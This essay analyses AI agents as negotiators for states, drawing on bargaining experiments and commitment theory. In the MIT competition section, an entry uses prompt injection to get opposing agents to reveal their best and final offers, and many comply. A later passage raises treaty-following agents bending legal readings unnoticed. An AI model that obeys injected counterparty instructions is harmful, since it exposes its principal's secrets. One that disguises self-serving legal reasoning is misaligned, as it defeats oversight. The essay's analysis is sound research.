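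Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played this game against copies of themselves 2,160 times. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain. Liang and Xu also calculated an equilibrium of the game. Equilibrium players would get practically all of the gain, and they would need 1.25 rounds on average, where the models took 2.98. If delay shrinks the gains, as it did in most versions of the game, the models' share drops to 66%, against 96% in equilibrium. (How much this matters for a state is unclear, since a round takes a language model seconds.)

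Differences in the prompts explain most of the gap between 95% here and roughly 60% in AgenticPay. Liang and Xu gave both sides the payoff formulas, costs and probabilities, and hid only one fact. AgenticPay's agents had to guess how much the other side valued every term. Language models seem to be good at calculating an efficient deal when told what each side wants, but much worse at finding that out from an opponent. A treaty negotiation is more like AgenticPay in this respect.

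Weaker models also accepted deals that lost money, against explicit instructions. The three models in the weakest group did so in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini did so more than a third of the time. Nearly all of these failures came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, so the problem may already be disappearing.

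### Compared with people

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares humans and AI directly. In the study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour. If one player values blue at 20 cents and another at 90, both can gain by trading blue for green. Players took turns proposing a swap, which the other two accepted or declined, and nobody could chat.

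Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a purpose-built program that keeps a list of what the other players' values might be. Whenever someone accepts or refuses a trade, it removes the values inconsistent with that choice. It then proposes the trade with the largest gain for itself, weighted by the chance that someone will accept.

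| Players (game with three colours) | Share of the largest possible joint gain |
|---|---|
| People | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| Bayesian agents | up to 80% |

GPT-4o and the people performed about equally well, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, with 42% to 45% across the versions of the game. The selfish Bayesian agents created the most value for the group. They proposed trades that favoured themselves, and other players often refused, but the agents learned from each refusal, and every completed trade benefited both sides. GPT-4o, by contrast, often offered many chips for a few, sometimes at a loss to itself. Other copies of the model readily accepted, which left it without the chips for better trades later.

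So a generous AI delegate could leave its principal worse off without increasing joint gains. Not all models are generous, either. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared people with four language models in two-party bargaining and found that the models started from extreme positions and adjusted little to which side had more bargaining power. Default bargaining behavior seems to depend a lot on the model and the game.

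GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer agents compare better with humans. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports agents that outperform trained business students, and a GPT-5 agent in those tests did at least as well as the students. However, an agent can outperform a student by taking more of the joint gain without increasing it. Some evidence also suggests that delegating helps ordinary people. In a study of more than 200 participants by Zhu and colleagues, which Yang and Nyarko cite, people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better outcomes when the AI negotiated for them.

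None of these people were diplomats. The joint-gains hypothesis is about how AI delegates compare with professionals who have months to prepare, and no experiment has tested that yet.

### What the instructions change

An AI delegate's style depends partly on its principal's instructions. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated sales and multi-issue contracts in a round-robin tournament. Liang and Xu put the final count at 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so the competition compared instructions rather than models. The organisers, led by Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, used GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, to score every set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

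Warm agents, which were friendly and showed an interest in the other side's needs, reached more deals and did better on the organisers' main measures. Dominant agents claimed more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less joint value. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use "ruthless tactics", and other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and listen, then use everything it had learned to extract value, and it did well at both creating and claiming value.

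Entrants chose their own instructions, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The rankings also counted how satisfied the opposing agent was, which favours politeness. But these problems don't easily explain the high rate of walkouts against the ruthless agent, which shows that AI delegates don't agree to everything. Even the overall winner, NegoMate, reached a deal in only about four in five of its negotiations.

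NegoMate won by working out its goals, the importance of each issue and when it would walk away before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. A human negotiator can prepare just as thoroughly, but could hardly do so for 400 negotiations in a row.

Another strong entry, "Inject+Voss", tricked its opponents with prompt injection, which means sending a message that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction from its operator. The message asked the opponent to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would "not be visible to me". Many agents complied. A state's negotiator that did the same would reveal its secret mandate. AgenticPay included a small test of a different trick, in which a buyer paid the full price but slipped an outrageous clause into the text, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 consistently caught and refused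 such clauses. That is reassuring about hidden contract terms, but it isn't evidence that a newer model would keep a state's mandate secret.

Differences between delegates also affect who gets the gains. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini in Liang and Xu's game, the seller earned $931 on average, but when they swapped roles the seller earned only $680. The total gain was about as large as when equal models met. A state with a weaker delegate might therefore reach an equally efficient deal but get a much smaller share of the gain. The ranking of models isn't reliable across companies, however. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the most efficient models against a copy of itself but kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to rivals' models.

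### From a simulated sale to a treaty

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes closest to the subject matter of treaties. It simulates six countries that bargain once a year over tariffs and shares of each other's markets. A program checks the signed terms, ships as much as the exporters can produce and updates each country's economy. After five simulated years, each country gets a score that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether it obtained the supplies it needed. The language model was GPT-4o-mini throughout.

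| Negotiator | Agreement rate | Final economic score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the talks | 80% | 60.2 |
| Language model that plans and studies the results of past deals | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to what deals are worth. In their results it is a slightly better guide than that, since the five negotiators rank in the same order on both measures. But the plain language model agreed five times as often as the random negotiator and scored only about one and a half times as high. Some of its deals were too vague for the program to carry out, and others promised goods that the exporter could not supply. The best agent improved from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 runs by learning how its earlier deals had turned out, but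 states rarely negotiate the same treaty 20 times.

The simulation also shows how a Pareto improvement for two countries can hurt a third. If an importer promises one supplier 30% of its market, the other suppliers have to share the remaining 70%, even though they took no part in the negotiations. An AI mediator that serves only the signatories would count such a deal as a success. Kong and colleagues say they did not set out to model real diplomacy, so the result is useful for deciding how to score a treaty but doesn't predict how an actual treaty would fare.

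In all the experiments with scored deals, somebody wrote down each side's payoffs beforehand, a convenience no foreign ministry has. A trade ministry, a navy and a finance ministry may disagree about what their own country wants, and a government may discover its priorities only when it sees a draft. Yang and Nyarko's interviews suit that situation better than the older software's questionnaires, because the mediator asks late and in ordinary language. But their participants could paste from their role instructions. A government would have to be willing to tell a machine things it may not have told its own ambassador, and trust whoever runs the machine not to pass them on.

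Governments have more at stake than someone playing for a $3 bonus. Their lawyers would read every clause that an AI mediator proposed, so a government's acceptance would be stronger evidence that the proposal was good, but governments would probably accept less often. When many parties must all agree, a deal can be unlikely even if each party is very likely to accept. In the web-domain experiment, nearly 93% of individuals accepted the new proposal. If 20 governments each accepted with that probability, independently, all 20 would accept only about 22% of the time.

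Yang and Nyarko cite the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements for the whole group. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's. Agreeing with a statement is much easier than giving up a fishing quota, so this is better evidence that a model can find shared wording than that it can find acceptable treaty terms.

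Ratification makes post-settlement settlement harder, because the first agreement has to hold if the second proposal fails. A web domain is then transferred on the terms already agreed, but a government that has signed a treaty can often still decline to ratify it. Suppose A and B have signed the even split but not ratified it, and A learns from the mediator's proposal how much B wants Y. A could threaten to let the treaty lapse unless B gives up more for Y, and B, knowing this, may keep its priorities to itself. Waiting until both parliaments have approved the first treaty would make it much more secure, but each parliament would then have to vote again on the replacement.

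## How handing a negotiation to a machine can bind a state

A state that can still let a treaty lapse has something to threaten its partner with. In many negotiations, though, the side that can't change its mind has the advantage, as the economist Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he really won't do it, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. (The seller's best way out is to find the third person and pay for the buyer's release.)

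Hiring an agent can bind a negotiator just as the bet does. Schelling imagines a board of directors that authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months to raise the limit. Congress can bind American negotiators in the same way, as A's parliament did in the earlier example. An agent can also bind its principal by having different interests. A motorist's threat to go to court is less believable than his insurance company's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. A government could likewise hand a threat to someone whose salary depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the damage.

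Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he continually saw these ideas in practice during his five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. But they work only if the other side knows about them. If the seller never hears of the bet or the board, the buyer gives up his flexibility and gains nothing in return.

### Why the other side has to see the instructions

Economists later developed Schelling's idea into a theory of strategic delegation, in which a principal gives its delegate a goal different from its own to change what the other side does. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) is about company owners who reward managers for sales as well as profit. The same logic applies to two states that export the same mineral. Suppose mining costs $40 a tonne, and the price per tonne in dollars is 160 minus the two states' combined output in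 thousands of tonnes.

| Who sets output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, to maximise its own profit | $1.60m | $1.60m |
| A's sales-minded manager, and B itself | $1.80m | $0.90m |
| Sales-minded managers on both sides | $1.15m | $1.15m |
| Both states, limiting output together | $1.80m | $1.80m |

Two states, A and B, mine and sell the same mineral. If A hires a manager who earns a bonus on sales, the manager will mine more than profit alone would justify. B expects this to lower the price, so it cuts its own output, and A gains at B's expense. If B hires such a manager too, the two managers oversupply the market and both states lose. Each state does better by delegating, whatever the other does, even though together they would do better if neither delegated.

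Delegates don't have to make things worse. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any outcome on the Pareto frontier can become the only equilibrium. The fish and water example gives an idea of how. If A and B each pay their delegate only for a deal worth at least 70 to their own side, the only deal that pays both delegates is (70, 70). If A sets its target at 80 and B at 47, the delegates will agree on (80, 47) instead. The theorem doesn't provide a way to choose the targets.

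This depends on the other side seeing and trusting the contract. If A's contract is secret, B has no reason to cut its output in response. A then does best to tell its manager to maximise profit, B expects this, and both end up with the $1.60 million they would have made without managers. The same happens if A can show B one contract and secretly substitute another.

Revising a contract openly is less of a problem. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines owners who can rewrite their managers' contracts before the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, but many more equilibria become possible. In the mineral example, these would include outcomes in which each state earns anywhere from $1.15 million to $1.80 million, the amount each would earn if they limited output together.

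### Delegates in the laboratory

Delegation can also benefit the side that delegates when it adds no commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy tested this in *Strategic Delegation* (2001) with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. The offer is already final, so a delegate can't make it firmer. Proposers who used a delegate still got a larger share, whether they chose to delegate or were required to. Perhaps people are less willing to reject a greedy offer when somebody else delivers it.

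Responders, by contrast, got a smaller share when they used a delegate whom the proposer could not observe, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tougher offers. A state might suffer the same way if its rivals think its AI delegate will accept any deal. Rivals would have had good reason to think this of the weakest models in Liang and Xu's game.

A proposer can also pretend to delegate. *Lying about Delegation* describes a version of the game in which the responder can't check whether the third person really decides or is only a scapegoat for the proposer. A minister could similarly claim that a computer system doesn't allow a better offer when the minister is actually setting the terms.

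Human intermediaries also interpret the limits they are given. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set an upper or lower boundary on what their agent could offer. The boundary ruled out offers beyond it, but otherwise affected the agents about as much as a non-binding suggestion would have. An AI delegate might take a limit more literally, or it might also treat it as a hint, and the other side would want to know which before relying on the limit.

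### Which features of a machine strengthen the bond

A government can show its rival the instructions it gave an AI delegate. It could also show a diplomat's instructions, but the rival would still wonder whether the minister had privately given different ones. With software, it may be possible to rule out private instructions. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program runs beyond the reach of even the computer's owner. The chip can issue a cryptographic certificate of which code is running inside. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by less than 7%, so a large language model could run in such an environment.

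They also list attacks that have extracted secrets from such chips, such as timing how the chip uses its memory. A state that runs the delegate in its own building has physical possession of the chip and a large intelligence service that can attack it. The two states could put the hardware in a neutral country or under joint guard, but they would have to leave their delegates' secrets there.

A machine also doesn't get tired or worry about its career. Schelling noted that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, but a simple program can be written to reject every offer below 80. A language model is less reliable at holding to such a limit, as the prompt-injection entry in the MIT competition showed.

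An AI delegate could conclude a deal before a minister had time to object, which makes its offers hard to retract. But the minister can also send it new instructions in seconds. Schelling's messenger is bound because he is far from home and cannot get new orders before time runs out, whereas an AI delegate with an open line to the capital can. To recover the messenger's bargaining advantage, a state would have to cut off communication with its delegate or delay any change of instructions by, say, 30 days.

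Even then, the state could switch the delegate off, replace it or refuse to honour what it signed. A certificate from a chip proves which program is running, but not what the government will do tomorrow or whether the program has legal authority to bind the state. A rival would have to judge how much the government would lose by breaking the commitment, much as it does now with a promise made on television.

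### Do people believe a threat held by a machine?

The nearest evidence on this comes from nuclear weapons. An automated launch system doesn't negotiate, but it would carry out a threat that its owner might not. The Soviet Union built a partial version called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who would decide whether to use it.

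In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British citizens and politicians to imagine that Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or aircraft against its forces. Some participants read that President Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

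Among 800 members of the public, those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. In the group that read about it, 20% strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 10.9% in the other. Still, between 42% and 47% of participants favoured crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to backfire in the long run by increasing support for military spending, but it had no significant effect on that support.

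The first survey stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would have the last word. That wording is strong, since a real system might well have an override, and Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from two further surveys, one of about 1,060 members of the public and one of 117 Members of Parliament. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), reports a credibility gap of over 13 points among the public. The politicians were nine points more willing to back down when the threat was automated, yet on average they did not think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can reason with a computer.

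A difference of nine percentage points among 117 politicians is about ten people, and each politician read both versions, which made the contrast hard to miss. An earlier version of the research, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), calls the evidence across the three surveys "somewhat inconsistent". Still, the evidence probably shows that automation can make a threat somewhat more effective once people accept that the automation is real.

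In the surveys, every participant in the automated condition read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would be unlikely to prove this by sharing the source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings an advantage, governments also have a reason to bluff about using it. States have also made some commitments to limit automation. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

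### How the inability to commit can cause a war

Forbidding commitment would stop states from using it to extract concessions and make threats, but states also fight wars because they can't make commitments. Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a costly and risky fight. He found essentially two reasons why rational governments might miss it. They have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, and they may be unable to bind themselves to the settlement.

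Suppose A and B dispute a territory that will yield 100 a year for two years. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes the whole yield from then on. B would have a 60% chance of winning today, but A is arming fast, and by next year B's chance will be down to 10%.

A war now is worth 110 to B (60% of 200, less the cost of 10) and 70 to A. If they instead split the yield 60–40 in B's favour in both years, B gets 120 and A gets 80, so both prefer this to war. But next year a war would be worth nothing to B (10% of 100, less 10), so A could keep the entire yield and B would have no reason to fight. Even if A hands over everything this year, B gets only 100 in total, less than the 110 it expects from war. B therefore attacks now, although neither state has any secrets and both know of a deal they would both prefer.

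*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the race for superintelligent AI. It concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is higher because a state about to fall hopelessly behind can't rely on generous promises from the state about to overtake it.

If A could bind itself today to next year's 60–40 split, B would have no reason to attack. An AI delegate would help only if A could not overrule it next year, when A will be stronger and have more to gain from doing so.

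### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The players can then cooperate even in a game they play only once, with no court to enforce their promises.

Suppose again that A controls the river and B controls the fishing grounds. Each must decide whether to deliver what it controls or keep it, without seeing the other's choice. Each values what it controls at 30 and what the other controls at 70. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

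| | B delivers | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **A keeps** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 30 more by keeping the river. B has the same incentive, so both keep what they have and end up with 30 each.

Suppose A submits a program that delivers if the other program's text is identical to its own and keeps otherwise. If B submits the same program, both deliver and each state gets 70. If B submits any other program, A's program keeps the river, and B gets 30 by keeping the fish and at most 30 by doing anything else. Neither state can gain by changing only its own program, so this pair of programs is an equilibrium.

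Each program only has to compare two texts, without predicting or understanding the other program. This suits neural networks, whose billions of numbers are easy to compare even though nobody can read them. But the method is fragile, since one extra space in B's file would make A's program keep the river. Two foreign ministries would never write the same program by chance, so they would have to agree on a text beforehand, as they do with a treaty. Schlegel and Sun also point out that such schemes run into difficulty when a player can't fully inspect the code or when somebody can modify it afterward.

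Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues showed in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) that, with a suitable set of conditional commitments, every feasible pair of average payoffs in a two-player game can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. The commitments must always produce an outcome, so they can't be circular. For example, if A commits to doing whatever B does, and B commits to doing the opposite of what A does, no pair of actions satisfies both.

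In the example, each state can always secure 30 by keeping what it has. If the programs can use a shared lottery, they can therefore support any weighted average of the four outcomes in the table that gives both states at least 30. These include (70, 70), but also about (87, 30), (30, 87) and the original (30, 30). The theorem shows that commitment can make nearly every deal stable, including the bad ones, but it does not determine which deal the players will choose. If A's program accepts only one deal and B's accepts only another, both states may be left with 30.

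### Machines that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposes a commitment device that looks more like existing diplomacy. States would agree a treaty in the usual way and then deploy AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where this would breach the treaty. The proposal is mostly about what happens after the negotiation and largely leaves aside AI that negotiates or drafts. But a delegate could offer more in negotiations if the other side knew that the AI agents carrying out the deal would keep to it.

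Suppose a treaty forbids attacks on power grids, and an official tells an agent to map the weak points of a neighbour's electricity network. Before accepting the task, the agent writes out its reasoning. It notes that the goal may raise a treaty problem, finds the relevant article and considers plausible readings of it. If the text doesn't settle whether mapping counts as an attack, the agent consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely the task is to breach the treaty and compares this with the level of legal risk the parties have agreed to accept. If the risk is above that level, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative; otherwise it goes ahead.

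For this to work, the agent must be good at law and use it in reaching its decision. AI-written submissions entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading moot court in international law, scored from average to superior, with some near-perfect marks, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law, but when pressed turned out to have done a general literature search instead. An agent inclined to please its government might also reason its way to a convenient reading of the law, and if it were skilled enough at legal argument, it could do so without anybody noticing.

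Governments may want AI agents that interpret treaties in their favour. When a treaty is ambiguous, a foreign ministry's lawyer looks for the most favourable reading that is still defensible, whereas a neutral judge looks for the best one. If each state's agents behave like its lawyers, they will interpret the same treaty somewhat differently. States could also manipulate the evidence that agents use. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter takes account of how the parties have applied a treaty in practice, and a state could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests restricting agents to authenticated records and giving a human tribunal the final say.

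The law of state responsibility also has a gap. The UN's International Law Commission has written that an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being or group. If an AI agent's conduct doesn't count as the state's own, the state can disown a breach, and a clever agent might conclude that a treaty between states doesn't apply to it. The proposed remedy is a treaty clause that makes the parties responsible for what their agents do. Without such a clause, existing law might still suffice, because people deploy and instruct the agents and the state keeps effective control over them.

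The hardest condition is that each party must be able to verify that the others' agents follow the treaty, and still follow it after every update. This includes agents on secret government networks. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre is running an approved model, or the agents could connect to a certified server that audits random samples of their legal reasoning. Neither method would reveal a second, unrestricted system in a hidden data centre. A state could also divide a forbidden operation among many agents, so that each small part passes that agent's legal check.

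The argument for effective control relies partly on the state being able to stop an agent immediately. That ability makes the state responsible, but it also lets the state escape the commitment. If an agent refuses an order, the government can switch it off and give the job to a person or another system. In the territorial dispute, A would have a strong reason to do this next year. Treaty-following agents could still help B if switching them off were slow and visible, because B would then have some warning before A broke its promise. If A could switch them off overnight, B would be no safer than with a written promise and would still have a reason to attack now.

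## What bargaining theory says when both sides commit

In the territorial dispute, B attacks because A can't bind itself to a promise. When A and B bargain over the fish and the river, the ability to bind themselves can also cause trouble, because each state may commit to a demand. Economists have modelled this since the 1950s. In their models, two sides who both commit can end up with nothing, though how often this happens varies between models.

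### Two states and one demand

Suppose each state must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to wait or to commit to rejecting any deal worth less than 85 to it. If both wait, they settle on 70 each. If only A commits, A takes all of X and half of Y, and B accepts the other half of Y, worth 35 to B, because breakdown would give it 0. If both commit, no deal can meet both commitments.

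| | B waits | B commits to 85 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 70, 70 | 35, 85 |
| **A commits to 85** | 85, 35 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. By committing, a state gains 15 if its rival waits and loses 35 if its rival also commits. Each state does best to wait if the other is sure to commit, and to commit if the other is sure to wait, so the game has two equilibria in which one state wins and the other gives way. Each state prefers the equilibrium in which it wins, and nothing in the game determines which one they will play.

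There is also an equilibrium in which each state commits with the same probability, p. Committing and waiting must then yield the same average payoff, since otherwise both states would always choose the better option. Committing yields 85(1 − p) on average and waiting yields 70(1 − p) + 35p, which are equal when p is 0.3.

Both states then commit 9% of the time, and the talks fail. Each state expects 59.5, when it would have had 70 if neither could commit. Breakdowns account for 6.3 of the 10.5 points lost. The other 4.2 disappear in talks that succeed, because a state that is as likely to concede 35 as to win 85 averages only 60. (No minister has to roll dice for this to apply. The 0.3 can simply describe how unsure each government is about what the other will do.)

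Suppose breakdown means a war worth −100 to each state, and everything else stays the same. Committing against a committed rival is now much more dangerous, so p, the probability that each state commits, falls to 0.1 and the talks fail only 1% of the time. Each state's expected payoff is 66.5, which is higher than when breakdown was harmless. In general, if breakdown is worth −L to each state, p = 15/(50 + L).

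This reassuring result holds only if each state judges the other correctly. If both keep committing 30% of the time, as they would if breakdown were worth 0, each expects only 50.5. Overconfidence makes the outcome worse. A state that sees only a 5% chance of its rival committing expects about 76 from committing and 68 from waiting, so it commits. If both states think this way, both commit and go to war. A more damaging breakdown is therefore dangerous mainly when the parties misjudge each other, while a less damaging one gives both sides more reason to commit.

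### Nash's demand game

The example fixes the demand at 85, but a real government chooses how much to ask for. In 1953 the mathematician John Nash analysed a game in which two players name their demands at the same time. If some available deal meets both demands, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

Any two demands that just fit together form an equilibrium. A's best demand is 85 if it expects B to demand 35, and 70 if it expects B to demand 70. Both states demanding 100 is also an equilibrium, since a state whose rival insists on everything gets 0 whatever it does.

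Nash narrowed these possibilities by assuming that the players are slightly unsure which deals are available. A player who demands more then gets a larger share if there is a deal, but runs a larger risk of getting nothing. As the uncertainty shrinks, this trade-off leads both players towards the deal with the highest product of their gains over breakdown. In the example, that deal gives each player a gain of 70, for a product of 4,900, while gains of 85 and 35 have a product of 2,975.

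For Nash, a little uncertainty made bargainers moderate. Schelling thought uncertainty about the other side's commitment could just as easily produce an impasse. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) point out that the two views differ sharply and that the outcome depends heavily on the rules. They cite a version of Nash's game in which players may wait before naming a demand, and in each of its two equilibria one player gets almost everything.

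### Commitments that may not hold

Most commitments can fail. A parliament may repeal the law that bound its negotiators, or voters may turn out not to care. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models this possibility, and Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) gives a simpler version of the model.

Two governments divide a pie of size 1. Each announces a demand before it knows the penalty for backing down. With probability q, the penalty exceeds the value of the whole pie, so the government must stick to its demand. Otherwise there is no penalty. If the demands clash, each government learns its own penalty but not its rival's, then decides whether to stick or give in.

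In one equilibrium, both governments demand (1 + q)/2. If q is 0.4, each asks for 0.7, although both know they can't both get it. The talks fail when both costs are high, which happens with probability q², or 16%. Each government expects 0.42, less than the 0.5 from an even split. Yet neither wants to lower its demand, because it would have to ask for only 0.3 to be compatible with its rival's 0.7.

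If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Suppose q is 0.4 and both governments plan to ask for half. If one of them asks for nearly everything instead, it has a 24% chance of roughly doubling its share, which happens when its own cost is high and its rival's is low. It has a 16% chance of losing its half, which happens only when both costs are high. On average it gains by asking for more, so the plan to ask for half is not an equilibrium.

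Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, an attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, however large the demand, and a side that tries has a small amount deducted from its payoff. Both sides then try to commit to demanding everything at stake, and conflict follows when both succeed, which happens with probability q². A side that doesn't try still gets nothing if its rival's attempt succeeds. Conflict ends 25% of negotiations if attempts succeed half the time, and 81% if they succeed 90% of the time.

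This suggests that a more dependable machine would not make bargaining safer. A government that hands its demand to a delegate it can't easily overrule raises q, the probability that its commitment holds. The logic changes only when commitments are certain to hold, because committing isn't worth even a small cost against a rival who is sure to hold firm. One side may then take everything while the other gives way, but an outcome with a high probability of conflict is also possible.

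Each side in this model knows what a deal is worth to the other, so the inefficiency does not come from private information as it does in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The key finding of this research, according to Miettinen's *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), is that costly commitments that may fail can make inefficiency unavoidable. Even an AI mediator that knew both states' priorities perfectly could find them locked into incompatible demands.

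### When backing down has a price

In these models, a government can back down either freely or not at all. More often, leaders can back down from a public commitment but suffer political damage at home, called an audience cost. The damage may be a few lost votes or a lost election, and the leader may not know which when making the demand.

Dutta's example is the 2011 dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their demands, nobody knew whom the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed enormous support for Hazare, who would have lost a lot of credibility by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down.

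When audience costs can take any value, demanding more becomes less attractive. Suppose that A demands 0.9 of the pie and B demands 0.6. A would get 0.4 by conceding, while B would get only 0.1, so a moderate cost is enough to stop B from conceding but not A. A's larger demand has therefore strengthened B's commitment. If both sides face the same uncertain cost and can observe it almost exactly before deciding, the side with the larger demand concedes. Each side then wants to undercut the other, and Dutta shows that, if neither randomises its opening demand, this continues until the demands are compatible and the talks never fail. If the two costs are independent, the same happens when high costs are common enough, but the talks can fail when low costs are more likely.

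A program that rejects every offer below 85 cannot back down, so it resembles the more dangerous all-or-nothing case. A state worried about breakdown might prefer a delegate that can concede, with the state bearing a known penalty if it does.

Audience costs can also do damage when the talks succeed. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed how in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). Two leaders each announce a share of the pie that they promise to bring home, and then take turns making offers. A payoff one round later is worth only δ times as much as the same payoff now. A leader who brings home less than promised pays φ for each unit of the shortfall. In equilibrium, the first leader publicly demands

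(1 + φ₁) / (1 + δ + φ₁ + φ₂)

and the second leader demands the same with φ₂ in place of φ₁ on top. A leader whose voters punish broken promises more severely can therefore ask for more.

If δ is 0.5 and both φs are 1, each leader demands 2/3.5, or about 0.57. The two demands add up to 1.14, so at least one leader will have to disappoint the voters. The leader who makes the first offer proposes to keep the 0.57 demanded. The other would get 0.43, which is 0.14 short of the promise and leaves 0.29 after the audience cost. Refusing and making the next offer would also be worth 0.29, half of 0.57, so the second leader accepts at once. If each leader is equally likely to go first, each expects the average of 0.57 and 0.29, or 0.43.

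| Who makes a public demand | First leader expects | Second leader expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the first | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The leaders reach a deal without delay. The only loss is the audience cost, a seventh of the pie, that one leader bears for breaking a promise, and both knew that one of them would have to. The leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over delivering the fish and the water. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret. Judging AI delegates only by how often they reach agreement would miss this loss.

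Secrecy would help AI delegates in the same way, as long as their principals hadn't already announced a target publicly. If δ is close to 1, the demands are nearly compatible and little is lost. Delegates that exchange offers every few seconds lose almost nothing by waiting for the next round, which puts δ close to 1, so fast bargaining could reduce this waste.

Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, found that war becomes an equilibrium outcome when both sides use public commitments for leverage, even if neither has private information. They also suggest that a leader who declares a territory indivisible may be doing so only to gain leverage, so compromise remains possible.

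### What happens after a clash

Models with a single round of demands make failure look more final than it usually is. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, two bargainers whose demands are incompatible can each hold firm or concede, and the penalty for conceding grows with the size of the concession. If both hold firm, they make new demands in the next round. In every equilibrium Dutta considers, they eventually reach a deal, and the only loss is from delay.

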